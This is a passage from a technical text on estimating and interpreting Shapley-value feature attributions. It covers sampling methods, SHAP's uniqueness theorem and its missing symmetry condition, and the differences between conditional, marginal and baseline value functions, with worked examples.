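Features differ in variance, so an equal number of samples for each is inefficient. The 2014 algorithm first draws a minimum number for every feature to estimate its variance. It then gives each further sample to the feature $j$ with the largest expected reduction in squared error,

$$\frac{\sigma_j^2}{m_j} - \frac{\sigma_j^2}{m_j + 1},$$

where $m_j$ is the number of samples $j$ already has, and updates the variance estimate as it goes. Choosing one step at a time is optimal, given the variances, because each extra sample for a feature helps less than the one before.

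Suppose we have 10,000 samples to divide among ten features. The samples for one feature have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the samples for each of the other nine have a standard deviation of 0.05. The best allocation gives about 5,300 samples to the first feature and 530 to each of the others. This cuts the expected sum of squared errors by two thirds compared with giving each feature 1,000.

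Štrumbelj and Kononenko also replaced the random draws with a Sobol sequence, a series of points that cover a space more evenly than random ones. They compared all four combinations of the two refinements. Using both worked best, but most of the gain came from adaptive allocation, and the Sobol sequence added little. With adaptive allocation alone, they could explain predictions in real time for models with a few dozen features.

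In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues sampled each player's increments separately for each position in the ordering and took more samples at the positions where the increments varied most. The gains averaged around 30%. However, when the players are features, the number of feature-position pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and each pair needs its own samples.

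### One walk through an ordering

The algorithm above draws a new ordering for each feature, but a single ordering can give an increment for every feature. We start with the random input $y$ and replace its values with those of $x$, one feature at a time in the order $O$, until the input equals $x$ after $n$ replacements. This takes $n+1$ predictions and gives $n$ increments, whereas sampling separately for each feature would take $2n$ predictions.

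Castro, Gómez and Tejada used every sampled ordering for all players in this way. The idea of sampling orderings is older. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that Mann and Shapley used random sampling in 1960 to study voting power in the United States electoral college.

The increments in one walk also sum to $f(x) - f(y)$, so the estimates always sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output for the inputs drawn, even after a single walk. With separate samples for each feature, the sum is right only on average. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026), which applies the method to the factors behind a climate model's response, makes the same point about shared orderings and shows that the number of orderings needed to control the errors of all factors at once grows only with the logarithm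 of the number of factors. If the increments lie between $-1$ and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 152,000 orderings for ten features and 244,000 for a thousand, again for an error of 0.01 with 99% probability. Each walk is longer with more features, so the number of predictions still rises slightly faster than the number of features.

The drawback of walks is that every feature gets the same number of samples, which rules out adaptive allocation. Walks are therefore more attractive when the variances are similar across features than when a few features account for most of the error.

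### Reversed orderings

A feature that comes early in one ordering comes late in its reverse. If its increments in the two orderings tend to deviate from the Shapley value in opposite directions, their average varies less than the average of two independent samples. If their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the average is $\sigma_i^2(1+\rho)/2$ instead of $\sigma_i^2/2$. A positive correlation would increase the variance, so the benefit depends on the game.

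For games in which features interact at most in pairs, averaging over one ordering and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. The SHAP documentation had stated this, but Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) found no published proof and supplied one in *Shapley Values*. The result follows from how a walk assigns the interactions $I(W)$ from the derivation of the contributions. The interaction of two features appears in the increment of whichever comes later. Reversing the order gives it to the other feature, so averaging gives each of them half, as the Shapley value requires. An interaction of three features goes to the last of them in the original ordering, and to the first of them when that ordering is reversed. Averaging gives those two features half each and the middle one nothing, although all three should get a third.

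One example in Mayer and Wüthrich has five features. The first two interact only with each other, and the other three have a three-way interaction.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.112 | 0.600 | 0.784 |
| One ordering and its reverse | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.552 | 1.481 | 0.343 |

The estimates for features 1 and 2 are exact after one pair of walks. Those for the other three are far off, but they sum to 0.272, as the exact values do. In general, if no feature interacts with features outside its group, each group's total is correct from the first ordering, and further orderings only improve the division within the groups. *PolySHAP* (2026) reports that a similar pairing of coalitions substantially improves regression-based estimators.

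Pairing an ordering with its reverse does not remove the variance from the random choice of $y$. In the "1 OR 1" example, the variance is $7/64$, of which $4/64$ comes from the ordering and $3/64$ from the input. Walking through an ordering and its reverse with the same $y$ removes the ordering part, because the only interaction is between two features. Removing the rest requires averaging the output over all four possible inputs at every step. One ordering and its reverse then give exactly $1/8$.

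### Spreading the orderings more evenly

Mitchell and colleagues compared the existing sampling methods on six tabular data sets with 8 to 107 features. The models were boosted decision trees, whose Shapley values can be computed exactly. Reversed orderings had the lowest error in every experiment, ahead of plain random orderings and the position-by-position sampling of Castro Cantalejo and colleagues, which required too much computation to run on the two data sets with the most features.

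A reversed ordering is as different as possible from the original. To extend this idea to larger sets of orderings, Mitchell and colleagues represent orderings as points on a sphere, where an ordering and its reverse lie opposite each other. Their orthogonal method picks random directions at right angles to one another, adds the opposite directions, and converts each into the nearest ordering. For $n$ features, this gives $2(n-1)$ well-separated orderings. With few samples, the method did about as well as reversed orderings alone, and with more samples it did better on all six data sets. Orderings based on a Sobol sequence did worse than reversed orderings on four of the six.

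They also tried methods that choose each new ordering to be as unlike the earlier ones as possible. These did well with 8 and 10 features but did worse than reversed orderings with 90 and 107. One of them, kernel herding, was compared with reversed orderings on a measure of how unevenly 1,000 orderings are spread. With ten features, it roughly halved the measure, from 0.027 to 0.013. With 200 features, it lowered the measure only from 0.027 to 0.026, and generating the orderings took four minutes. There are so many possible orderings of 200 features that selecting them carefully has little effect.

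### What current software does

The permutation estimator in SHAP, the library that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper, goes through each ordering forwards and then backwards. It averages the output over all the background data at every step, so only the ordering is random. Each forward and backward cycle takes $2(n+1)$ evaluations per background row, and the older interface runs ten cycles by default. For 30 features and 100 background rows, explaining one instance takes up to 62,000 predictions.

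SHAP also has an estimator that extends the 2010 algorithm. It draws single rows from the background data, so that data can be the whole training set. Its default budget is $2n + 2048$ evaluations, or 2,108 for 30 features, which allows about 35 differences per feature if split equally. If each feature had the variance of the "1 OR 1" example, plain sampling would give a 99% margin of error of about ±0.14, which is larger than the contribution being estimated.

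The R function *permshap* calculates the values exactly for up to eight features. For more, it samples orderings and goes through each one forward and backward, with each feature coming first in one of every $n$ orderings. It also reports standard errors. By default it stops when the largest standard error falls below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest contributions, or when it reaches an iteration limit. According to *permshap*'s documentation, the Python library SHAP provides neither standard errors nor early stopping, although SHAP lists an option for error bounds. Another Python library, shapiq, offers the original method of Castro, Gómez and Tejada.

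### Errors that more samples cannot remove

All these methods converge to the Shapley values of one game. Mayer and Wüthrich derive their error estimates for a fixed value function and do not address how to choose it. A standard error indicates how far an estimate may be from that game's Shapley value, but does not measure whether the game was the right one to use.

The standard error leaves out the error that comes from the choice of background data. Results labeled exact in *permshap* are exact only for the selected background rows, and it draws 200 of these by default if the user supplies none and there is enough data. In the "1 OR 1" example, each contribution is half the share of background rows that are "0 OR 0". Because that share varies between random sets of 200 rows, the contribution varies too, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. The reported contribution can therefore easily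 be 0.14 instead of 0.125, even though the calculation for the chosen rows is exact. Using more background rows would reduce this error, but sampling more orderings would not.

Drawing more rows from an unsuitable reference population does not help either. When features depend on each other, the mixed inputs may also combine values that never occur together, and more sampling only measures the model's output for those inputs more precisely. In the "1 OR 1" example, the contributions depend on how common a 1 is in the reference population, and with enough samples an estimator can estimate them as precisely as the user wants for any population, suitable or not.

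## What SHAP unifies and what its uniqueness theorem proves

By 2017, there were several methods for explaining a single prediction, only some of them based on Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee argued that six existing methods give the same kind of explanation, and that Shapley values are the only explanations of this kind with three desirable properties. They called their version SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

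The six methods share a form, but that form barely restricts the attributions they produce. The uniqueness theorem omits a condition it needs and, like Shapley's theorem, doesn't specify which game to use.

### An explanation as a small model

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model. People can understand a simple model directly, but not a deep network, so a simpler explanation model $g$ is used to approximate the network for one instance.

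The input to $g$ is a list of $M$ zeros and ones, in which 1 means that a feature is present and 0 means that it is absent. One feature can represent many raw inputs, such as all the pixels in a patch of an image. Each explained instance $x$ has its own list $x'$, called its simplified input. A mapping $h_x$ turns any such list $z'$ into an input for the original model, with $h_x(x') = x$. For a loan applicant's income, age and debt, the list $(1, 0, 1)$ might stand for the applicant's own income and debt combined with an average age.

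A setting of the switches is a coalition under another name, and its value is the model's output for the corresponding input:

$$f_x(z') = f(h_x(z')).$$

An additive explanation is an explanation model of the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

which is a constant plus one number for each feature that is switched on.

### Six methods in one form

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, finds these numbers by regression. It samples settings of the switches, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to settings close to $x'$. Switching a feature off deletes a word from a text or replaces a patch of an image with the average of neighbouring pixels.

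DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network and compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a baseline input $r$ that the user chooses. Switching a feature off means setting it to its baseline value. The feature attributions sum to $f(x) - f(r)$, so the constant term in the additive explanation is $f(r)$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also passes a prediction back through the network. Lundberg and Lee credit the developers of DeepLIFT with observing that layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation fixed at zero. A switched-off feature therefore has the value zero.

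The other three methods already used Shapley values. Shapley regression values, from a 2001 paper by Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin, are computed by retraining the model without the features that are switched off. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, Shapley sampling values, averages over those features instead. Quantitative input influence, by Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick, is a broader framework for measuring how inputs affect decisions. It includes a sampling method nearly identical to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's.

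Retraining and averaging fit the definition only loosely. Retraining replaces $f$ with another model, and an average can be a number that $f$ never outputs, such as the null prediction of $3/4$ for "1 OR 1". *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment written after discussions with the SHAP authors, drops $h_x$ and defines $f_x$ directly, which avoids the problem. This does not weaken the theorem, which uses $h_x$ only to obtain $f_x$.

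### Three properties and a theorem

**Local accuracy** means that the explanation model matches the original model for the explained instance:
$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i x'_i, \quad \text{where } \phi_0 = f_x(0).$$
This is the Shapley efficiency property with the constant $\phi_0$ written explicitly.

**Missingness** requires that a feature absent from the instance, such as a word that does not occur in the text, receive no attribution (if $x'_i = 0$, then $\phi_i = 0$). All six methods have this property, and it has no effect when every feature is present. The dummy axiom instead concerns features that are present but do not change the model's output.

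**Consistency** requires that, for any two models $f$ and $f'$, if feature $i$'s increment to every coalition is at least as large for $f'$ as for $f$, then $\phi_i(f', x) \ge \phi_i(f, x)$. This is Young's strong monotonicity applied to models instead of games.

Theorem 1 of the SHAP paper states that only one additive explanation has all three properties. If every feature is present, the numbers in that explanation are the Shapley values for $f_x$. The formula printed in the paper has the wrong weights, and it requires the factorial of $-1$ when every switch is on. The paper's errata list this as a typo.

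The argument for SHAP then has four steps:

1. An explanation of a prediction should be additive.
2. It should satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency.
3. The mapping $h_x$ is fixed.
4. The Shapley values are therefore the only possible explanation.

Lundberg and Lee concluded that any method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

### A shared form leaves the numbers open

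Step 1 excludes explanations made of rules or examples, and those that report interactions separately. It excludes little else, because any constant and any $M$ numbers define an additive explanation.

The OR function outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 if both are 0. For the instance "1 OR 1" with "0 OR 0" as the baseline, the Shapley explanation has a constant of 0 and gives each input $1/2$. An additive explanation can also be fitted by weighted regression, as LIME does. With a weight of 1 for the instance itself, $1/2$ for each case with one input set to 0, and $1/4$ for the baseline, the constant is $4/9$ and each input gets $1/3$.

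| Switches on | Model's output | Shapley explanation | Weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| One | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

Both explanations are additive and use the same four outputs of the same model. They differ only in their regression weights, since a suitable choice of weights would produce the Shapley values.

LIME's usual weights and the weights that produce Shapley values can give a feature's estimated effect opposite directions. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the preprint that preceded the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee found this for some effects in a decision tree that used all ten of its features.

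### What local accuracy costs

No additive explanation can match the OR model at all four settings, because the model is not additive. Local accuracy determines where the errors occur. The Shapley explanation is exact when both switches are on or both are off, but it is wrong by 0.5 when only one is on. The weighted regression is slightly wrong about the prediction, but much closer when one value is missing. Someone who wants to account for the whole difference between two outputs needs local accuracy, but the regression may be preferable for finding out what would happen without one feature.

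NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the SHAP paper in 2017, published its reviews. One reviewer thought that local accuracy "seems too restrictive". Another called the superiority of SHAP values "contentious" and gave the example of a unit in an image network that outputs zero unless its input closely matches a pattern. When the output is zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered. SHAP could still give positive numbers to the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative numbers to the rest, even for an image of pure noise. The reviewer later wrote that the authors had addressed the concerns, but the example is still valid because local accuracy fixes only the sum of the numbers, and large positive and negative numbers can cancel.

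### Consistency against proportional sharing

Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when its effect grows, which seems hard to reject. But, like Young's condition, it also requires a feature with the same increments in two models to have the same attribution in both.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares Shapley values with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the instance. In one example, the model is $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, the instance is $(5, 1)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$, so the two features share a total of 216. Shapley values assign 170 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$. Integrated Gradients assigns 180 and 36, which is the same five-to-one ratio as the feature values. It satisfies a proportionality axiom, which requires attributions proportional to the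 feature values whenever the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi find the Integrated Gradients result "a bit more principled" in this example.

A second model also depends only on the sum, and outputs 0, 1, 5 and 96 when the sum is 0, 1, 5 and 6. In both models, $x_2$ raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 91 if it is added second.

| Model | Total | Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Proportional shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
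|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ | 216 | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 |
| Second model | 96 | 50 and 46 | 80 and 16 |

Consistency requires $x_2$ to have the same number in both rows, but proportionality and local accuracy together require it to have one sixth of the total in each, so no method can satisfy all three. The case for proportionality is that units of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable in both models, so each unit should count equally. The case for consistency is that switching $x_2$ on has the same effects in both models. The choice depends on whether the explanation is about units of input or about whole features being present or absent, and the theorem assumes the latter.

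### The missing symmetry condition

Step 4 does not follow even if one accepts the first three steps. Young's theorem also requires symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee's 2016 preprint listed. The 2017 paper dropped symmetry on the grounds that consistency implies it.

The three printed properties do not imply symmetry. The rule that divided the three men's earnings using only the order A, B, C satisfies all three but breaks symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi published a counterexample of this type, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a smaller one. Its model outputs 0 with both features off, 1 with only one on and 3 with both on. The two features are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5, but a rule that uses only one order gives 1 to the first feature in that order and 2 to the second.

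The properties as printed allow any weighted average over the orders in which features arrive. The comment on SHAP's uniqueness traces the error to a line in the proof that holds only if the names of the features cannot affect the explanation. It also argues that unequal weights can be reasonable. In its hypothetical example, an analyst estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19. The estimate is 0.10 with no information and 0.98 once the analyst knows that the worker has no dry cough, has a fever and has tested positive on a nasal swab. The fever adds 0.10 to the estimate if the analyst learns of it first, but 0.03 if the analyst already knows only the swab result.

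Staff usually check for a cough and a fever before they take a swab. The table compares Shapley values with an average over only the two orders in which the swab comes last, using the comment's probabilities.

| Evidence | All six orders | Swab last |
|---|---|---|
| No dry cough | −0.033 | −0.050 |
| Fever | 0.072 | 0.100 |
| Positive swab | 0.842 | 0.830 |
| Sum | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Both columns satisfy the three properties. The right-hand column is closer to what a fever check adds in practice. Equal weights are a sensible default for debugging a model whose inputs all arrive together.

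Adding symmetry as a condition fixes the theorem, as van Batenburg proves. Symmetry and consistency must apply only to features that are present in the instance. Otherwise symmetry could require a present feature to have the same attribution as an absent one, which missingness sets to zero, and the attributions might then not add up to the prediction. The corrected theorem shows that a method that departs from Shapley values violates at least one of local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry, which is a weaker conclusion than Lundberg and Lee's.

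### One answer for each mapping

The corrected theorem gives one answer for each $f_x$, so the attributions depend heavily on step 3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, uses the model $x_1 x_2$ and the instance $(1, 1)$ to show how much the choice of baseline matters, since each baseline defines a different $f_x$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, each feature gets $1/2$. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

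Someone with good reasons for a particular $f_x$ learns from the uniqueness theorem how to divide the total, though not whether that $f_x$ was the right choice. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore go too far when they say that the variety of Shapley values in use makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

### The mapping that SHAP uses

Lundberg and Lee made their own choice of mapping. They define SHAP values as the Shapley values of the conditional expectation

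$$f_x(z') = E[f(z) \mid z_S],$$

where $S$ is the set of features that are switched on and $z_S$ contains their values in the explained instance. The constant is the null prediction, which they call the base value. The conditional expectation stands in for the model's output on an input with gaps, which most models cannot accept.

Conditional expectations are difficult to estimate, and the paper offers two optional simplifications. One is the assumption of independent features, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko had also made:

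$$E[f(z) \mid z_S] \approx E_{z_{\bar S}}[f(z)],$$

where $\bar S$ contains the features that are switched off.

The other simplification also assumes that the model is linear, and replaces each unknown value with its mean:

$$E_{z_{\bar S}}[f(z)] \approx f([z_S, E[z_{\bar S}]]).$$

Replacing missing features with their means needs only one prediction per coalition, but the mean may be an impossible input. Suppose a model computes $x_1$ OR $x_2$, where each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we want to explain its prediction for $(1, 1)$. OR can be written as $\max(x_1, x_2)$ or as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, and the two formulas agree for every possible input. At the mean input $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, however, the first gives $1/2$ and the second gives $3/4$. Each feature therefore contributes $1/4$ under the first formula and $1/8$ under the second, and only the second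 matches the exact calculation.

These simplifications link the older methods to SHAP. Lundberg and Lee treat LIME's mapping as equivalent to the mapping that uses means. They also show that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if its baseline is the mean input and the network is treated as linear.

Their improved version, Deep SHAP, computes Shapley values for the parts of a network and combines them layer by layer. The theorem does not cover the result, which can depend on the order in which the network performs its operations. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product of three features that all equal 1, with a baseline of zeros. If the network multiplies the first two features before the third, Deep SHAP gives the first two $1/4$ each and the third $1/2$. If it multiplies the last two first, the first feature gets $1/2$ and the others get $1/4$ each. In both cases, each feature's Shapley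 value for the whole function is $1/3$.

For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's Corollary 1 repeats Štrumbelj and Kononenko's formula, $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$. But the corollary also sets $\phi_0$ equal to the model's intercept $b$, and local accuracy requires

$$\phi_0 = b + \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j E[x_j].$$

In the earlier model $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, raising the mean of $x_1$ to $1/2$ raised the null prediction to 5. If the intercept of 4 were used as the constant, the explanation would add up to 3 instead of the prediction of 4. Lundberg and Lee's published paper still has this error, although its definition of local accuracy includes the clause $\phi_0 = f(h_x(0))$, which rules it out. The preprint lacks that clause.

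### What SHAP took over and what it added

The 2016 preprint presents its method, then called expectation Shapley values, as an extension of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already compared predictions with the average prediction, used conditional expectations, assumed independence and sampled orderings. Lundberg and Lee added the links to LIME and DeepLIFT, the appeal to Young's theorem and a way to estimate Shapley values by weighted regression.

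Lundberg and Lee also introduced new graphics. One shows the contributions as bars that push the output up or down from the base value. Another rotates many of these plots and stacks them to show patterns across a data set. Marital status was the most powerful predictor in the stacked plot for a model of 2,000 boosted trees that predicts whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. They took this as a sign that many of the reported incomes were joint incomes.

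The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* says that Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the approach to machine learning, and that it became widely used with the SHAP paper and software library.

### The test on handwritten digits

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether explanations closer to Shapley values are more useful for changing a prediction. They used a convolutional neural network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. For images of an 8, they used each method's contributions to choose 20% of the pixels to mask, trying to change the network's prediction to a 3. They measured the change in log-odds over 20 random images.

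Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP, LIME, the original DeepLIFT and a newer DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values more closely. They report that estimates closer to SHAP values performed better. The version they submitted left out LIME. They added it after a reviewer objected, using single pixels as features instead of LIME's usual patches.

This evidence is modest because it covers only one network, one pair of digits and 20 images. The two DeepLIFT versions also explained a normalised form of the network's last linear layer, while SHAP and LIME explained its final output. Masking can't show that one set of numbers is uniquely correct, because the result depends only on which pixels a method selects. Two explanations with very different numbers would score the same if they selected the same pixels.

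### Disagreement in practice

The methods' common form has not made their results agree in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with tools such as LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

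All but one of the 25 said that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top $k$ features that two explanations share, so two top-five lists with three features in common score 0.6.

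They applied the measures to six explanation methods, four data sets and eight predictive models, and found that the methods often disagreed across types of model and data. The comparison includes gradient-based methods as well as LIME and SHAP, so it does not isolate the effect of sharing the additive form. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

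Sarpong and Commey accept that LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients all share the additive form, and say the methods differ in how they compute the numbers. They still state the uniqueness theorem without symmetry, but they stress that it does not determine the value function. In their view, asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and they want studies to report the value function and reference behind every explanation. In a lecture on Shapley values, Lee (2022), one of SHAP's two authors, likewise listed how to remove a feature as the first challenge, ahead of how to estimate the values.

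## What it means for a feature to be unknown

Someone who does not know a loan applicant's income can infer it from the applicant's age and job, ignore those clues and consider the incomes of the whole population, or use a fixed figure. Each approach defines a different value function, but researchers use the term "Shapley values" for the results of all three.

### Three value functions

Let $x_S$ be the known values of the explained instance, $\bar S$ the set of unknown features, and $X$ a random member of the reference population. The conditional game uses

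$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

which is the average output over the people who share the known values. If only income is known, these are the people with the applicant's income. The marginal game uses

$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

It keeps everyone in the population but overwrites their incomes with the applicant's. The baseline game replaces the population with a single reference input $r$:

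$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}).$$

| Game | Other names | Question about the applicant's income |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Observational, on-manifold | How does the expected prediction change when we learn this income? |
| Marginal | Interventional, off-manifold | How does the prediction change, on average, when we enter this income in place of another person's? |
| Baseline | Baseline Shapley | How does the prediction change when we enter this income in place of one chosen person's? |

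The marginal game takes all the unknown values from the same person, so it preserves the correlations among them and breaks only those between known and unknown features. Quantitative input influence, the framework of Datta, Sen and Zick, draws each unknown value separately, which also breaks the correlations among the unknown features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can change even the null prediction. Suppose the model multiplies two features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Their product averages $1/2$. If the features are drawn separately, both equal 1 only a quarter of the time, so the average falls to $1/4$. For the instance $(1, 1)$, their Shapley values then sum to $3/4$ instead of $1/2$.

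### When the games agree

If the features are independent, the conditional and marginal games are identical. For a linear model, the baseline game with the mean input as its baseline equals the marginal game, even when features are correlated, because the average output of a linear function is its output at the average input. All three games therefore match when the model is linear, the baseline is the mean input, and the features are independent.

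Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that, for any baseline, there is a population whose conditional game is arbitrarily close to the baseline game. In one such population, the features are independent, and each nearly always takes its baseline value and very rarely the explained instance's value. Even when some features are known to take the instance's values, the others are almost certainly at the baseline. The formula for the conditional game therefore does little to determine the game's values until someone specifies the population.

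### A feature that the model ignores

The games can disagree about whether a feature matters at all. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. For the instance $(1, 1)$, the coalitions have these values:

| Known features | Conditional game | Marginal game |
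|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the third row. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, but setting $x_2$ to 1 doesn't change the output. In the conditional game, whichever feature comes first adds $1/2$ and the other adds nothing, so each contributes $1/4$. In the marginal game, $x_1$ contributes $1/2$ and $x_2$ contributes 0.

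All of Shapley's axioms hold for the conditional game $v$, even though $x_2$ receives credit and the model never uses it. The dummy axiom applies only to players who add nothing to any coalition, and $x_2$ adds $1/2$ to the empty one. The two players are interchangeable in this game, so the symmetry axiom requires equal shares. Janzing and colleagues object that users instead want a feature to get zero if $f$ does not depend on it.

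The features do not have to be exact copies. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional contribution for a linear model with two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho\,\beta_2 x_1 - \rho\,\beta_1 x_2}{2}.$$

The first term is the marginal contribution. The formula assumes that the expected value of one feature, given the other, is proportional to the other, as it is for normally distributed features. If the model does not use $x_1$, so that $\beta_1 = 0$, the feature's contribution is still $\rho \beta_2 x_1 / 2$.

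When the model uses both features, correlation makes their contributions more equal. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, study the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the instance $(1, 1, 1)$, with normal features of mean 0. If the features are independent, the contributions are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.99, Rozenfeld's formula gives 1, 2.495 and 2.505, so these two features get almost equal contributions even though $x_3$ has the larger coefficient.

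### Contributions that contradict the model

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which an unused feature receives a large contribution. The model is $y^2$, which does not use a second feature, $x$. The population has three kinds of member, and $\varepsilon$ is a very small probability.

| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | Output $y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
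| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The instance being explained is the rare one in the first row. Its output is 25 and the null prediction is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the two features. Learning either $x = 5$ or $y = 5$ identifies the row, so the conditional game gives each feature 11.25. Someone who had removed $x$ from the model for fairness might wrongly conclude from this attribution that the model still depended on $x$.

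A feature's contribution can also fall when increasing the feature raises the model's output. In another of their examples, the model is $100x + y$, and the population consists of $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in equal numbers. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1, but the contribution of $y$ in the conditional game is about 16.1 for the instance $(1,0)$ and about $-7.9$ for $(1,1)$. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only together with $x = 1$, so knowing that $y = 0$ implies a high output.

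These results follow from the definition. Estimating conditional expectations by averaging predictions over the data rows that match the known values creates a separate problem. If every value in the explained instance is unique in the data, as is common with continuous features, any single value identifies the row. The first feature in each ordering then gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so all features get equal contributions regardless of the model.

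Sundararajan and Najmi observed both problems in a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but the conditional game also gave contributions to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten contributions identical. Averaging over similar rows instead of exact matches helped, but the contributions then depended on how similar the rows had to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for choosing. The noise result is evidence against estimating the conditional game from exact matches, but not against the game itself, because a tiny measurement error barely changes what can be inferred from a patient's blood pressure.

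They also argue that conditional contributions are not additive across models. If $y$ is the only player in the model $y^2$, it gets all 22.5, and it gets nothing from a second model, $x$, in which it is not a player. But for the sum $x + y^2$, each feature gets 13.25. This argument changes the set of players between calculations. If both features are players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, for a total of 13.25, so additivity holds.

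The example shows that conditional contributions depend on which unused features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues found the same in health survey data on 25,535 people, with a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but when they added it to the explanation, it received credit and the other features became relatively less important. In the marginal game, the contribution of body mass index was zero.

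### The case for a single baseline

As a remedy, Sundararajan and Najmi state the axioms for the model instead of the game. A feature that $f$ ignores must then get a contribution of zero, and two features that play the same role in $f$ must get equal contributions if their values match each other in the instance and in the baseline. They also require that contributions not depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, and that raising a feature in the instance not lower its contribution if the output never falls when that feature rises.

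They prove that, under some technical conditions, only Baseline Shapley satisfies these requirements together with efficiency and additivity. This result goes further than the uniqueness theorem for SHAP because it also determines how to remove a feature once the baseline is fixed. But it applies only to explanations of the difference between an instance and one baseline. It does not show that this comparison is better than one with a whole population, and the user still has to choose the baseline.

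That choice can be useful when a rejected loan applicant wants to know only about things that can change, such as a missing diploma. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age contributes nothing and the explanation concerns the other features.

If no baseline stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest drawing baselines at random from a population and averaging the results. This approach, called the marginal game, still gives zero to features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi object that it violates symmetry, since features with the same role and the same value can receive different contributions if that value is rarer for one of them. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value farther from its average should contribute more to a prediction's distance from the average, which is what the method is meant to explain.

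### Entering a value and observing it

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal game mainly on causal grounds. A high income that we observe is evidence about a person's age and job, but setting the income by hand gives no such evidence, because it leaves the other features as they were. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(X_1 = x_1)$ for setting a variable, to distinguish it from observing that $X_1 = x_1$.

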